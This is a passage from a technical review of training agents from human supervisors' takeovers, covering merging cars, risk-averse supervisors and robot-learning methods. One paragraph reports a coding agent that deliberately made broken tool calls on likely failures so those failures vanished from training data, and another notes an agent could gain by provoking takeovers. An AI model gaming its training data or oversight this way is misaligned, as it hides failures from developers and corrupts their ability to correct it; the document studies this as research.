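The same thing can happen to an agent with both a task reward and a takeover penalty. The agent doesn't see the outcome of an action that a takeover stops, so it receives the penalty and also loses the reward it would have earned for finishing.

In the merging example, merging is worth 8 seconds more than waiting, after allowing for the small chance of a conflict. Suppose a nervous supervisor takes over in 90% of attempts, and a takeover means waiting for the next gap. The engineers want to know how large a penalty, F, they can set before the car stops trying to merge.

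Imagine first that the supervisor could only register an objection, and that the car always finished its merge. It would gain the full 8 seconds every time and pay the penalty in 90% of attempts, so merging would be worthwhile if

$$8 - 0.9F > 0, \quad \text{that is, } F < 8.9 \text{ seconds}$$

With real takeovers, only one attempt in ten finishes. The car gains 8 seconds in that one and pays the penalty in the other nine:

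$$0.1 \times 8 - 0.9F > 0, \quad \text{that is, } F < 0.89 \text{ seconds}$$

The limit is ten times lower. A penalty of one second is enough to make the car wait, even though the benefit is eight seconds.

The effect is much weaker if the supervisor takes over less often:

| Attempts the supervisor stops | Limit if attempts could finish | Limit with real takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 s | 72 s |
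| 50% | 16 s | 8 s |
| 90% | 8.9 s | 0.89 s |
| 99% | 8.1 s | 0.08 s |

When the supervisor rarely steps in, hidden outcomes hardly matter and a moderate penalty is safe. As the takeover rate approaches 100%, the largest safe penalty approaches zero. RLIF has no task reward, so it doesn't take the 8 seconds into account, and any penalty is enough to make the agent avoid the task.

Saunders and colleagues also trained comparison agents whose actions nobody blocked after the first phase. In two of the games, they set the penalty for a catastrophe well above the most the agent could earn in a whole game. A penalty that large makes sense if every penalised action really is a catastrophe. But a car that faced a penalty of 100 seconds would stop merging if the supervisor objected to just 8% of its attempts, even if it could have completed every merge.

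As in the warehouse, the car can learn to avoid merging without any penalty if it has an alternative. Suppose a side road saves 2 seconds over waiting. Merging saves 8 seconds, but the supervisor lets the car finish only one time in ten, so the average saving is 0.8 seconds. The car takes the side road, although merging would save four times as much time if the supervisor always let it finish.

### Changing what goes into the log

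These calculations assume that the training software treats the takeover as a consequence of merging. Orseau and Armstrong propose treating it as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour. The log would then record braking as the car's choice, and only completed merges would count towards the value of merging. They prove that Q-learning, a standard algorithm, can then learn the original task despite the interruptions. But the proof requires the agent to keep trying every action, so it doesn't apply if interruptions stop every attempt from the start.

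Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted attempts from the log is likely to introduce a bias of its own. Jackson and colleagues ran into a related problem with Cursor's coding agent. They had been discarding examples in which the agent made an invalid call to a tool, such as the one for reading files. The agent learned to make broken calls on purpose in tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures then disappeared from the training data. They fixed this by keeping the broken calls as negative examples.

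If engineers deleted every attempt that a supervisor interrupted, the agent would no longer be penalised for provoking a takeover. It could benefit from provoking one when it was about to fail, because the attempt would then be deleted. The engineers would also lose the records of takeovers that prevented real accidents.

### Why the caution persists

Once the car stops trying to merge, its training data no longer contain merges. A new supervisor might be willing to let it merge, but the car would first have to try an action that it has learned to avoid.

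Agents occasionally try unpromising actions during training, but this corrects the mistake slowly. If the car attempts a merge at one junction in 100 and the nervous supervisor lets one attempt in ten finish, the car completes one merge per 1,000 junctions. Conflicts occur in 1% of merges, so the car would pass about 100,000 junctions for every conflict it experienced. It would need to pass several times as many junctions to estimate the risk reliably.

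The supervisor doesn't learn much either. Someone who believes that 4% of merges end in a conflict, when the true figure is 1%, could correct that belief by watching a few hundred merges. But they stop nine in ten, so they see few outcomes, and they see none once the car no longer tries to merge.

Takeovers become rarer as the car stops merging, and fewer takeovers usually count as progress, so the company's records look excellent. The company will notice the delay only if it also measures how long the trips take, much as Jackson and colleagues monitored how often their coding agent made edits.

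Forgetting could weaken the caution. Saunders and colleagues found that a trained Pong agent kept attempting the forbidden move about once every 100 games. Its probability of choosing that move swung between one in a billion and 30%, because as the mistake became rare, further training overwrote what the agent had learned about it. When they turned learning off and had the agent always choose its preferred action, the attempts stopped.

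A car might similarly lose some of its reluctance and try to merge again. If the nervous supervisor is still overseeing it, the next takeovers would restore the penalty. A calmer supervisor would let the car complete its merges, and it could learn that they are worthwhile. But engineers can't rely on forgetting as a remedy, because the car would also lose some of its justified caution.

### Several supervisors

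A fleet has many supervisors. When an agent copies their corrections, the supervisors' differences average out to some extent, because a policy that averages its data moves only slightly towards one slow driver among ten.

Penalties combine differently. Suppose that n supervisors share the work equally and that supervisor i takes over with probability φᵢ. The agent experiences the average:

$$\bar{\phi}(s,a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_i(s,a)$$

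This average is zero only where no supervisor ever takes over. If the agent can avoid takeovers completely, D_min therefore contains only behaviour that every supervisor accepts. One driver in ten who always stops a merge is enough to exclude merging, even if the other nine never object. Pronovost and colleagues did not study groups of supervisors, but this result follows from their definition of D_min.

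An agent trained on several supervisors' pooled takeovers can be more cautious than any one of them. One supervisor may dislike merging in the rain, another after dark and a third in front of lorries. Only merges in dry daylight with no lorry coming would then avoid a takeover, although each supervisor would have allowed many others. If ten supervisors each objected to a random fifth of junctions, independently of one another, only about 11% (0.8 to the power of 10) would draw no objection.

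RIFT has the same problem when ω is very small, because it also settles on one of the behaviours with the fewest takeovers. With a larger ω, the prior policy can outweigh an objection that only a few supervisors share. A task reward helps even more. If one supervisor in ten always stops the merge and the rest never do, takeovers occur in 10% of attempts, and according to the table above, the car keeps merging under any penalty below 72 seconds.

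Impatient supervisors also change the result, because their takeovers penalise waiting. Suppose seven supervisors in ten are nervous and stop every merge, while the other three are impatient and take over whenever the car waits. The car waits, because waiting leads to a takeover in 30% of cases and merging in 70%. If three were nervous and seven impatient, it would merge, even at a junction where the nervous three were right to stop it.

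## Whether takeovers can reveal a supervisor's risk attitude

If engineers knew how risk-averse a supervisor was, they could work out which takeovers a risk-neutral person would have made. Training the agent only on those would undo much of the effect of the supervisor's risk aversion. But engineers may not be able to tell how risk-averse a supervisor is from the takeovers, because a risk-averse supervisor who regards a conflict as a nuisance can take over at exactly the same moments as a risk-neutral supervisor who regards it as a disaster.

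### Two supervisors with identical logs

In the merging example, a merge saves b seconds and has a probability p of causing a conflict, which costs L seconds. Suppose that one supervisor, Ruth, is risk-averse. She counts a conflict as 200 seconds and judges each merge by its CVaR, the average of its worst outcomes, with α = 5%. If p is no greater than α, conflicts fill a share p of those worst outcomes and ordinary merges fill the remaining α − p. The average is

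$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{p(b-L) + (\alpha-p)\,b}{\alpha} = b - \frac{pL}{\alpha} = b - p\left(\frac{L}{\alpha}\right)$$

The last expression is also the expected value of the merge for someone who counts a conflict as L/α seconds, which is 4,000 seconds when L = 200 and α = 5%. So Tom, who is risk-neutral but uses that figure, values every such merge exactly as Ruth does and takes over at the same junctions.

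Watching them for longer doesn't help if the chance of a conflict never exceeds 5%. They would still agree after a million junctions. More varied hazards wouldn't help either if the total chance of anything going wrong stayed at or below 5% each time, because Tom would count every loss as 20 times what Ruth does.

This matters when engineers rely on the supervisor to learn how bad a conflict is. Suppose the log records a takeover at a merge that would have saved 10 seconds with a 1% chance of conflict. If a conflict is as bad as a 200-second delay, the merge's expected value was 10 − 0.01 × 200 = 8 seconds, and the takeover was precautionary. If it is as bad as a 4,000-second delay, perhaps because it damages both cars, the expected value was 10 − 0.01 × 4,000 = −30 seconds, and the agent should learn to wait.

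### What separates them

Once p exceeds α, all of Ruth's worst 5% of outcomes are conflicts. A higher chance of conflict can't make that average any worse, so she values the merge at b − 200 from then on. Tom's valuation keeps falling. The table shows how much time a merge must save before each of them lets it go ahead:

| Chance of conflict | Ruth | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 s | 40 s |
| 3% | 120 s | 120 s |
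| 5% | 200 s | 200 s |
| 10% | 200 s | 400 s |
| 50% | 200 s | 2,000 s |

If a merge would save 500 seconds but has a 50% chance of conflict, Ruth values it at 500 − 200 = +300 and lets the car merge. Tom values it at 500 − 0.5 × 4,000 = −1,500 and takes over. A milder test also distinguishes them. If the merge saves 300 seconds with a 10% chance of conflict, Ruth values it at +100 and Tom at −100.

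A competent car's log is unlikely to contain either case. Few junctions offer a chance to save five minutes, and no company would put a car on the road if half its merges ended in a conflict. Ruth and Tom will therefore agree on most of the takeovers that engineers collect.

Even the 50% test can't distinguish Ruth from a third supervisor, Nina. Nina is risk-neutral and counts a conflict as 200 seconds, but she overestimates the chance of a conflict by a factor of 20, up to a maximum of 100%. When the true chance is 1%, she believes it is 20% and wants a saving of 40 seconds. When the true chance is 5% or more, she is certain of a conflict and wants 200 seconds. Her column in the table would be identical to Ruth's.

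To tell Ruth and Nina apart, someone has to give them the true odds. If Nina believes them, she will stop braking at the 1% merge, while Ruth will keep braking. Like Ruth, most people who answered Kwon and colleagues' traffic-light question chose to stop even when they knew the odds.

### Why behaviour alone is never enough

In this example, a conflict is only a measurable delay of 200 seconds. That rules Tom out only if we assume he cares about nothing except time, and we can't confirm that assumption from the log. A real collision also has no agreed equivalent in seconds.

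Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a much more general result. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a "planner", which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the result:

$$\text{planner}(\text{reward}) = \text{behaviour}$$

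Any reward function can fit any behaviour if the observer chooses a planner to match, even when the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. Suppose a supervisor brakes at every merge. She may want to arrive promptly but fear conflicts. She may also want only to press the brake and do so perfectly, or she may want conflicts and always choose the worst way of getting them.

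Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. A program for the supervisor who just wants to press the brake needs only a description of her behaviour and a few more instructions. A realistic program must also specify how strong each of her biases is and when it applies. The explanation that she wants conflicts is about as simple as the explanation that she fears them, because reversing the signs of the reward function and the planner changes one into the other.

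Part of this argument is unproven. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann accept that the sensible explanation would be the shortest in some contrived languages. They also conjecture, rather than prove, that realistic explanations are longer, and they support this with examples.

For Ruth and Tom, a preference for simplicity could do harm. Tom's attitude to conflicts can be described with one number (4,000), while Ruth's needs two (200 and 5%). An engineer who chose the simpler description would write Ruth's fear into the task objective.

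Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they go wrong. These assumptions don't come from observing behaviour. People make them about each other all the time, as when they see Ruth brake and assume she wants to avoid a crash.

The 50% test also assumes that each supervisor counts a conflict as the same number of seconds at every junction. A risk-neutral supervisor who counted a conflict as 4,000 seconds when it was unlikely, but as 400 seconds when the odds were even, would agree with Ruth in both cases. Only common sense rules out this supervisor, who sounds contrived.

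### Fitting risk attitudes to people's driving

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer what people want from what they do, usually on the assumption that they maximise their expected reward. Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, allow for people who are risk-averse. In their model, a person has a whole set of probability distributions in mind, called the risk envelope, and judges each action by its highest expected cost across that set:

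$$\rho(Z) = \max_{q \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}_q[Z]$$

Here Z is the uncertain cost of an action, 𝒫 is the risk envelope and q is one of the distributions in it. The envelope contains only the true distribution for a risk-neutral person and every possible distribution for the most cautious person, who therefore considers only the worst case.

CVaR fits into this scheme. In Ruth's envelope, the probability of any outcome can be up to 20 times its true value. A 1% chance of conflict can therefore become 20%, which makes the merge worth 10 − 0.2 × 200 = −30 seconds, the same as its CVaR. In this model, risk aversion is a kind of pessimism about the odds, which is why Ruth and Nina are so hard to tell apart.

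Singh and colleagues count this as an advantage, because the model can also represent a dislike of unknown odds. They describe a well-known puzzle in which people can bet on a ball drawn from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls or from one with an unknown mixture. People prefer the known urn whether the winning color is red or black. No single belief about the unknown urn explains both choices, but a person who expects the worst each time would make them.

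In the simplest version of the method, the researchers already know how bad each outcome is for the person. They start with every possible distribution and use each observed action to rule some out. If these values meet certain mathematical conditions and the person always acts optimally, the method can predict the person's actions exactly after enough observations.

The problem of Ruth and Tom returns when the costs are unknown too. The equations then contain only products of a probability weight and a cost weight. For the 1% merge, Ruth's product is 0.2 × 200 = 40 and Tom's is 0.01 × 4,000 = 40. Singh and colleagues can sometimes recover the two factors, because each set of weights adds up to 1. If v_j is the weight on event j and c_h is the weight on cost h, then

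$$\sum_j v_j c_h = c_h \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_h v_j c_h = v_j$$

This works when the data determine all the products, such as how much being too close matters when the car in front brakes and how much it matters when that car speeds up. It doesn't help if a cost arises in only one event, like the cost of a conflict in the merging example. Singh and colleagues warn that exact recovery is not guaranteed.

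### The driving-simulator study

Ten people drove a simulated car with a steering wheel and pedals, and were asked to follow an "erratic driver" as closely as possible without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds the leading car randomly carried on as before (30% probability), sped up (30%), slowed down (30%) or changed lanes (10%). Singh and colleagues told participants about the four manoeuvres but not their probabilities. After a minute of practice, each person drove for one minute to provide training data and another to test the model's predictions.

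Some people stayed close behind the leader, while others kept well back and often slowed down in advance. The risk-sensitive model predicted the distance between the cars better than a risk-neutral model for all ten participants, by between 2.6% and 22%. The improvement was largest for a driver who stayed about six car lengths behind. In this driver's fitted envelope, the chance that the leader would slow down was roughly 50% to 85%, while the true chance was 30%. For a driver who followed at about three car lengths, the envelope showed no clear distortion and the two models did about equally well.

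Another participant's results show that two different sets of goals can explain the same driving. The risk-neutral model attributed this person's caution mostly to penalties, with a weight of 0.19 on getting too close and 0.23 on falling behind. The risk-sensitive model put these weights at 0.07 and 0.64, which fits a driver who badly wanted to keep up but was pessimistic about what the leader would do. It also predicted the distance about 13% better. A car built from the risk-neutral weights would have a much larger penalty for following closely than one built from the risk-sensitive weights.

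Better predictions are good evidence that the risk-neutral model was missing something, especially since Singh and colleagues tested both models on driving held out from training. But the test minute came from the same game, so it can't show that the model divided the behaviour correctly between goals and risk attitude. Participants had seen only about 40 of the leader's manoeuvres during practice, so the driver who stayed six car lengths behind could have been risk-averse, like Ruth, or could have overestimated how often the leader slowed down, like Nina.

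The fitted envelopes can also be hard to interpret. For the participant with the two sets of goals, the envelope assigned a very low probability to the leader slowing down, although this person repeatedly braked early. Singh and colleagues attribute the early braking to uncertainty about whether the leader would speed up. That is possible but a strange reason to brake, and the study had no separate measure of risk attitude to check this explanation against.

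### Choosing cases that give the supervisor away

Much of what people do adds nothing to an estimate of their risk attitude. In an example with three possible events from *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019), the 31st and 47th demonstrations ruled out no further distributions. The paper points out that a robot is often the main source of surprises for the people around it, so it can choose informative ones.

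Their method predicts which part of the envelope a person's response to each event would test, then favours events that would test parts earlier responses haven't explored. In their experiments, the estimates converged faster and varied less between runs than when events were drawn from a fixed distribution.

For Ruth and Tom, the informative events have a large benefit and a chance of conflict above 5%. Engineers can stage these events safely in a simulator or with delays as the only losses, but they would then have to assume that a person's attitude to lost minutes carries over to collisions. That assumption holds in the models used here, because multiplying every loss by the same number leaves the modelled choices unchanged, but it may not hold for people.

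Another option is to ask people to choose between gambles. Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal (2023) developed a method for this in *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning*, intended for automated financial advice. It starts with a list of candidates, each combining a cost function with a risk attitude. After each answer, it reduces a candidate's weight according to how bad the answer would have been for someone with those preferences. If a supervisor accepts the merge that saves 300 seconds with a 10% chance of conflict, Tom's preferences lose weight because the merge is worth −100 to him, while Ruth's lose none.

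Cheng and colleagues prove that, for any two candidate sets of preferences, some question can tell them apart if there are at least three outcomes with different costs and some technical conditions hold. In simulations, questions designed to separate the leading candidates identified the right one much faster than random questions did. The proof assumes that the person's true preferences are among the candidates and that the person answers every question optimally.

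The method can't work when outcomes have only two possible levels of severity. If a trip can end only in a crash or no crash, everyone chooses the action with the lower chance of a crash, however risk-averse they are. Test drivers told to take over at any doubt are in much the same position, so their takeovers show what they think the dangers are but reveal almost nothing about their risk attitude. Logs from such test drives may be the largest available, but they are poorly suited to inferring risk attitude.

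Asking supervisors questions also has weaknesses. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people describe their values differently when the order of the questions changes. They also cite an experiment in which people disagreed about the rational choice between gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. A supervisor's answer about whether a takeover was excessive might therefore depend on how the engineer asks.

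### Measuring how reliable people are

Most methods for learning from people allow for error. They typically assume that a person chooses better options more often, to a degree set by a "rationality coefficient", β. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the person almost always chooses the best option. For a supervisor who can let a car merge or make it wait, this gives

$$P(\text{takeover}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta V}}$$

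where V is how much better merging is than waiting.

Researchers often set β to 1 for every kind of feedback. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) instead estimated β separately for demonstrations, comparisons between two routes, and emergency stops. They gave the person a goal, collected some feedback, and chose the β that best explained it. They then used this β to learn goals the program didn't know.

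In simulations with noisy feedback, the fitted β worked much better than the default and almost as well as the true value. Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it, because the program then took people's mistakes too seriously. In a study with seven people, fitting β improved learning from demonstrations, which the researchers had made difficult with slippery controls. Fitting made little difference for comparisons, which people found easy. The benefit was especially large when the program could choose which kind of feedback to request. The seven people did not give any emergency stops.

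This coefficient measures how erratic a person is, but a nervous supervisor makes errors in one direction. If merging is worth +8 seconds, the formula gives a takeover probability of 50% at β = 0 and less at any higher β, so no value of β can explain a supervisor who takes over 90% of the time. If the program also has to learn V, it will estimate that merging is worse than waiting for any positive β, by 2.2 seconds if β is 1 and by 22 seconds if β is 0.1.

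One simulation by Ghosal and colleagues supports this. When simulated people overestimated the chance of good or bad outcomes, fitting β to their demonstrations was no better than using the default. Fitting β did help with some other biases, such as short-sightedness, but for simulated emergency stops by short-sighted people, the improvement was slight and not statistically significant.

Their work does suggest a way to tell Ruth from Tom, although they did not propose it for this purpose. They note that a person with mistaken beliefs about how the world works will plan badly but can still compare two finished trips. Engineers could show a supervisor recordings of two such trips and ask which is better. Ruth would prefer a trip with a conflict to a conflict-free trip that took 300 seconds longer, and Tom would prefer the longer trip. Enough comparisons would show that L is 200 for Ruth and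 4,000 for Tom.

The engineers could then tell both supervisors that the chance of a conflict is 1% and observe how much time a merge must save before they allow it. For both of them the answer is 40 seconds. Since that threshold equals pL/α, the risk attitude follows:

$$\alpha_{\text{Ruth}} = \frac{0.01 \times 200}{40} = 5\% \qquad \alpha_{\text{Tom}} = \frac{0.01 \times 4{,}000}{40} = 100\%$$

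An α of 100% means that Tom is risk-neutral. Telling the supervisors the odds also resolves Nina's case, provided that she believes those odds. The calculation still assumes that CVaR describes how these people treat risk, and that someone calmly watching a recording weighs a conflict the same way as someone about to have one.

### Why takeovers are harder to interpret than driving

The people in the simulator study were driving, so they adjusted their speed continuously. The distance they chose showed how they balanced the risk of a collision against falling behind. A supervisor only decides whether to take over. If they stop a merge that would have saved 10 seconds, we can infer that they require a saving of more than 10 seconds to accept the risk, but not whether they require 11 seconds or 4,000.

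Engineers who controlled the junctions could narrow down the supervisor's threshold by halving the range each time. If they knew it was between 0 and 100 seconds, seven decisions would locate it to within a second. But a real log contains whatever junctions were on the route, and a real supervisor doesn't apply exactly the same threshold each time.

Takeovers are also infrequent. Singh and colleagues fitted their model to one minute of driving, whereas Waymo's test cars averaged about one disengagement every 210 miles in 2019. The long stretches without a takeover give some evidence of what the supervisor accepted, but only if the supervisor was paying attention, because a distracted supervisor produces the same record as a calm one until something goes wrong.

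A supervisor's takeovers also depend on how well they expect the agent to perform. In the simulator, the leading car behaved independently of the participant, with fixed odds. A safety driver's opinion of the car they are sitting in may change with every merge they watch and every software update. If their takeovers become rarer over a month, they may have become less risk-averse, or they may have learned that the car is good at merging. The model of emergency stops that Ghosal and colleagues use avoids this problem by assuming that the person can see the robot's planned path, which supervisors usually can't.

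None of these studies estimated a real supervisor's risk attitude from takeovers. Singh and colleagues fitted a risk model to people's own driving, and Cheng and colleagues tested their questions on simulated people. Korkmaz and Bıyık used real takeovers but fitted a risk-neutral model to them.

The combined quantity pL/α, with p and L as the supervisor sees them, is much easier to estimate. If one safety driver requires a saving of 40 seconds before allowing a merge and a colleague requires 4 seconds for the same merge in the same car, the first driver is ten times as cautious by this measure. This is enough to choose whose takeovers to review, but not to decide which driver is right.

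## Training methods that keep the task objective separate

Engineers don't have to work out how risk-averse a supervisor is if the agent can learn its goal another way. A robot that earns a reward whenever a peg goes into a hole can learn whether the operator's slow approach was necessary. RIFT lacks this kind of check because it relies on the prior policy for information about the task. Other methods leave the reward unchanged and change which takeovers enter the training data or when takeovers happen.

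Researchers designed most of these methods to cope with clumsy corrections, and their experiments show how well the methods do that. Whether the methods would also remove caution learned from risk-averse supervisors has to be inferred from how each one works.

### Using takeovers as hints

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces HIL-SERL, which trains a robot by trial and error while an operator stands by to take over. The robot's only reward is a point when a program classifies camera images as showing a finished task.

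The software stores the operator's corrections alongside 20 to 30 demonstrations and draws half of every training batch from that store. A separate network, the critic, uses these examples and the robot's own attempts to estimate how much reward each action leads to. The policy then shifts towards the actions with the highest estimates, rather than being trained to copy the corrections or demonstrations.

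Discounting gives the robot a reason to drop an operator's slowness, because a reward counts for less the later it comes. If each step of delay reduces a one-point reward for success by 1%, the reward is worth 0.37 points at the start when success takes 100 steps, and 0.13 points when it takes 200.

After one to two and a half hours of practice on real robots, the policies almost always succeeded at tasks such as assembling a computer motherboard and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower. Compared with policies that imitated the same amount of human data, they succeeded about twice as often on average and finished 1.8 times as fast. The humans may have been slow because of the controls rather than caution, but in either case the robot did not have to stay as slow as they were.

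HIL-SERL can need a lot of practice, though. In tests by Teegavarapu and colleagues, in which four people supervised simulated robot arms, it failed to learn within the 8,000 to 12,000 steps allowed for each task. Their method, Q-OIL, adds a bonus to the reward for every step the human controls. The bonus encourages the robot to try what the human did, while the task reward shows whether those actions were worth taking.

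### Why Q-OIL needs two critics

A bonus for human control can easily reward a robot for getting stuck. Suppose that finishing a task earns 1 point, each step under human control earns a bonus of 0.1, and a typical correction lasts 20 steps. A robot that finishes by itself gets 1 point, while one that jams its gripper, waits for a human to take over and then finishes gets about 3. An ordinary critic would spread the bonus back to the steps before the takeover, and so would assign a higher value to jamming the gripper than to finishing alone.

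Q-OIL prevents this by training two critics on different targets:

$$\text{task critic: } r + \gamma\, Q_{\text{task}}(s',a') \qquad\quad \text{optimistic critic: } r + b + \gamma\, Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')$$

Here r is the task reward, and b is the bonus, which is zero unless the human is in control. Both targets estimate future reward with the task critic, which is never trained on the bonus. The step that jammed the gripper therefore gains no bonus from the rescue that followed. The policy learns from the optimistic critic, so it slightly favours the human's actions in the situations where the human took them. It also copies the corrections, with a small weight of about 0.1.

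Teegavarapu and colleagues tested the design by varying the bonus from 0.01 to 0.5. As the bonus grew, the success rate hardly changed with two critics but fell with one. In a small test on a 20-by-20 grid, a single critic overestimated the value of every square the agent had visited, and the agent got stuck on the way to its goal.

The bonus limits inherited caution by capping how much the agent gives up to follow the supervisor. The merge, for example, is worth 8 seconds more than waiting. If the supervisor always brakes and the bonus is worth 2 seconds, the optimistic critic values waiting at 2 and merging at 8, so the car merges. Only a bonus above 8 seconds would make it wait. More generally, if the critics are accurate and we ignore the copying term, the agent never loses more than b by following a hint.

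Q-OIL and HIL-SERL store the supervisor's action in place of the agent's, much as Orseau and Armstrong recommend, so the lost time counts against braking and not against merging. But if the supervisor stops every merge, neither method's critic can be accurate, because it has no completed merges to learn from.

Q-OIL did well on real robots. On three tasks with a single arm, including unbuttoning a shirt, its success rates were 10 to 50% higher than those of the other methods, with almost 30% less human effort. Two harder tasks used two arms and started from a large pretrained model. The comparison method had the same task reward and copied corrections, but had no bonus:

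| Task | Full success, without bonus | Full success, Q-OIL | Time under human control, without bonus | Time under human control, Q-OIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a bottle into a backpack's side pocket | 0% | 50% | 25.2% | 18.1% |
| Pouring coffee beans from a test tube | 30% | 70% | 23.8% | 10.7% |

The pouring figures come from only ten attempts per method, and one person supervised each of the three single-arm tasks, so the results provide little evidence about how Q-OIL responds to supervisors with different temperaments. Teegavarapu and colleagues expect the bonus to fade as takeovers become rare, which is reasonable when the supervisor steps in because the robot is stuck. But a nervous supervisor keeps stopping merges however well the car performs them, so the bonus for braking would last as long as the car kept trying to merge.

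### Judging each correction by its results

Another approach keeps imitation but gives the agent a reason to prefer some of the recorded actions to others. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*, do this for the robot model that folds laundry and makes espresso. They train a value function to predict how many steps remain until the task is done, then use it to score every short stretch of recorded behaviour. In slightly changed notation, the score, or advantage, is

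$$\text{advantage} = D_{\text{before}} - N - D_{\text{after}}$$

where D is the predicted number of steps remaining and N is the number of steps in the stretch. If the robot had 100 steps to go and has 85 to go after 10 steps, the advantage is 100 − 10 − 85 = +5. If it still has 95 to go, the advantage is −5.

The software converts each advantage into a label that marks the behaviour as good or bad. The policy trains on all the data with the label as an extra input, and engineers set the label to "good" when they deploy the robot. The full training recipe more than doubled hourly completions on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate, and one robot made espresso for 13 hours straight.

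In principle, this is a good filter for inherited caution, because a needlessly slow correction makes less progress than the value function predicts and so should get the bad label. But some versions of the recipe exempt corrections from it. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), which adapts the recipe to humanoid robots for shops, gives every correction a good label whatever its estimated advantage. A policy trained this way on a nervous operator's corrections would learn to associate the good label with behavior such as creeping past a harmless cable.

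*ROVE* (2026), a project led by XPENG Robotics, rejects the assumption that corrections are always good. Its operators wear motion-capture equipment and a virtual-reality headset to control a humanoid robot. Before taking over, they must match their own pose to the robot's. Even skilled operators hesitate, pull back their hands or fumble at the start of a takeover.

ROVE divides each takeover into an adaptation stage, in which the operator gets used to the robot's position, and a recovery stage, in which progress on the task resumes. A value function scores both stages along with the rest of the data, and only the top 30% of behaviour is labelled good. Over three rounds of training, the success rate rose from 45% to 80% for erasing a whiteboard and from 57% to 87% for putting bread in a toaster.

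When the team trained on the same takeovers with HG-DAgger, which simply copies them, the robot did worse on both tasks than it did with demonstrations alone, and it often behaved hesitantly. So a real robot appears to have learned hesitation from its operators' corrections. However, the operators had trouble with the equipment, and nobody measured their attitude to risk. The team also did not report how long the hesitation lasted.

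A nervous supervisor can cause ROVE to penalise good behaviour as if it were failure. ROVE deducts 500 points at the end of the adaptation stage, compared with 1 point for each ordinary step, on the assumption that the robot was close to failing. This acts as a large takeover penalty, and it applies even if the supervisor panicked while the robot was doing well.

The other weakness comes from the way ROVE looks past clumsy data. Its value function is deliberately optimistic, giving good outcomes more weight than bad ones. For a set of possible outcomes X, the optimistic value m satisfies

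$$\tau\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max(X-m,\,0)\big] = (1-\tau)\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max(m-X,\,0)\big]$$

At τ = 0.5, m is the ordinary average, and a higher τ gives more weight to good outcomes. This is sensible if the bad outcomes come from fumbling, which the robot can learn to avoid. But the formula also gives less weight to bad luck. For example, a merge with an 8% chance of conflict might end at −190 seconds with a conflict and +10 without one. Its average is −6, so a supervisor is right to stop it, but with an illustrative τ of 0.9, m is +8.1. A method that removes needless caution in this way could also remove necessary caution.

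### Following supervisors where they are consistent

How closely a robot should follow a person can also depend on how consistent that person is. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025) noticed that people hanging up a decorative Chinese knot moved much the same way each time they picked it up, but varied a lot in the parts that needed precision. They concluded that the robot should imitate people in the easy parts and rely on its own trial and error in the others.

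Their method, SiLRI, has a task reward of 10 points for success and a charge of 0.05 for every other step. It also limits how far the policy may depart from the human data in each situation:

$$\big|\text{robot's action} - \text{average human action}\big| \le \kappa \times \text{spread of human actions}$$

The spread is the standard deviation, and the constant κ sets how strict the limit is. During training, the software raises the penalty for breaking the limit wherever the robot keeps breaking it. SiLRI reached a 90% success rate in at most half the time HIL-SERL needed, and it succeeded every time on some longer tasks where other reinforcement-learning methods struggled.

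SiLRI treats consistency as a sign of skill, but a supervisor can also be consistent out of fear. The rule can therefore make the car copy a driver more closely the more reliably that driver brakes for no reason. Suppose one driver passes every parked van at close to 10 km/h, with a spread of 1. With κ = 2, the car must stay between 8 and 12 km/h. If a more erratic driver averages 20 km/h with a spread of 8, the car can drive at anything from 4 to 36 km/h and can learn that 30 is fine.

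### Learning the path and the speed separately

When an operator corrects a robot by slowly steering its gripper around an obstacle, the route may still be excellent and worth learning from. Most policies predict where the arm should be at fixed time intervals, so the same route at a different speed looks like a different set of actions. *PathTime-VLA* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead predicts points at fixed distances along the route, and separately predicts how long the arm should take to move between them.

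For the parked van, this would mean recording the supervisor's line past it as a series of points two metres apart. Each gap takes 0.24 seconds at 30 km/h and 0.72 seconds at 10 km/h. The points are the same at either speed, so the policy can learn the line from the supervisor and learn the speed some other way.

Huang and colleagues train the policy in three stages. It first learns from demonstrations and takeovers, including their timing. In the second stage, the rest of the policy stays fixed while a small program learns by trial and error how much to speed up each short stretch of movement. The program receives a large reward for success, a large penalty for failure or a safety stop, and a small penalty for choosing slower speeds. In the last stage, the policy improves its routes by favouring those that led to success.

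The team compared the finished policies with those from the first stage, which ran at the pace learned from people. In the table, the number of successes per hour counts each failure as a full 60 seconds, and the first-stage figures apply the team's formula to its published results:

| Task | At the human pace | After all three stages |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting a peg | 19 of 20, 17.7 s, 173 per hour | 20 of 20, 9.1 s, 396 per hour |
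| Opening a microwave | 19 of 20, 32.1 s, 102 per hour | 20 of 20, 15.4 s, 234 per hour |
| Putting tape in a drawer and closing it | 19 of 20, 23.4 s, 136 per hour | 18 of 20, 14.2 s, 173 per hour |

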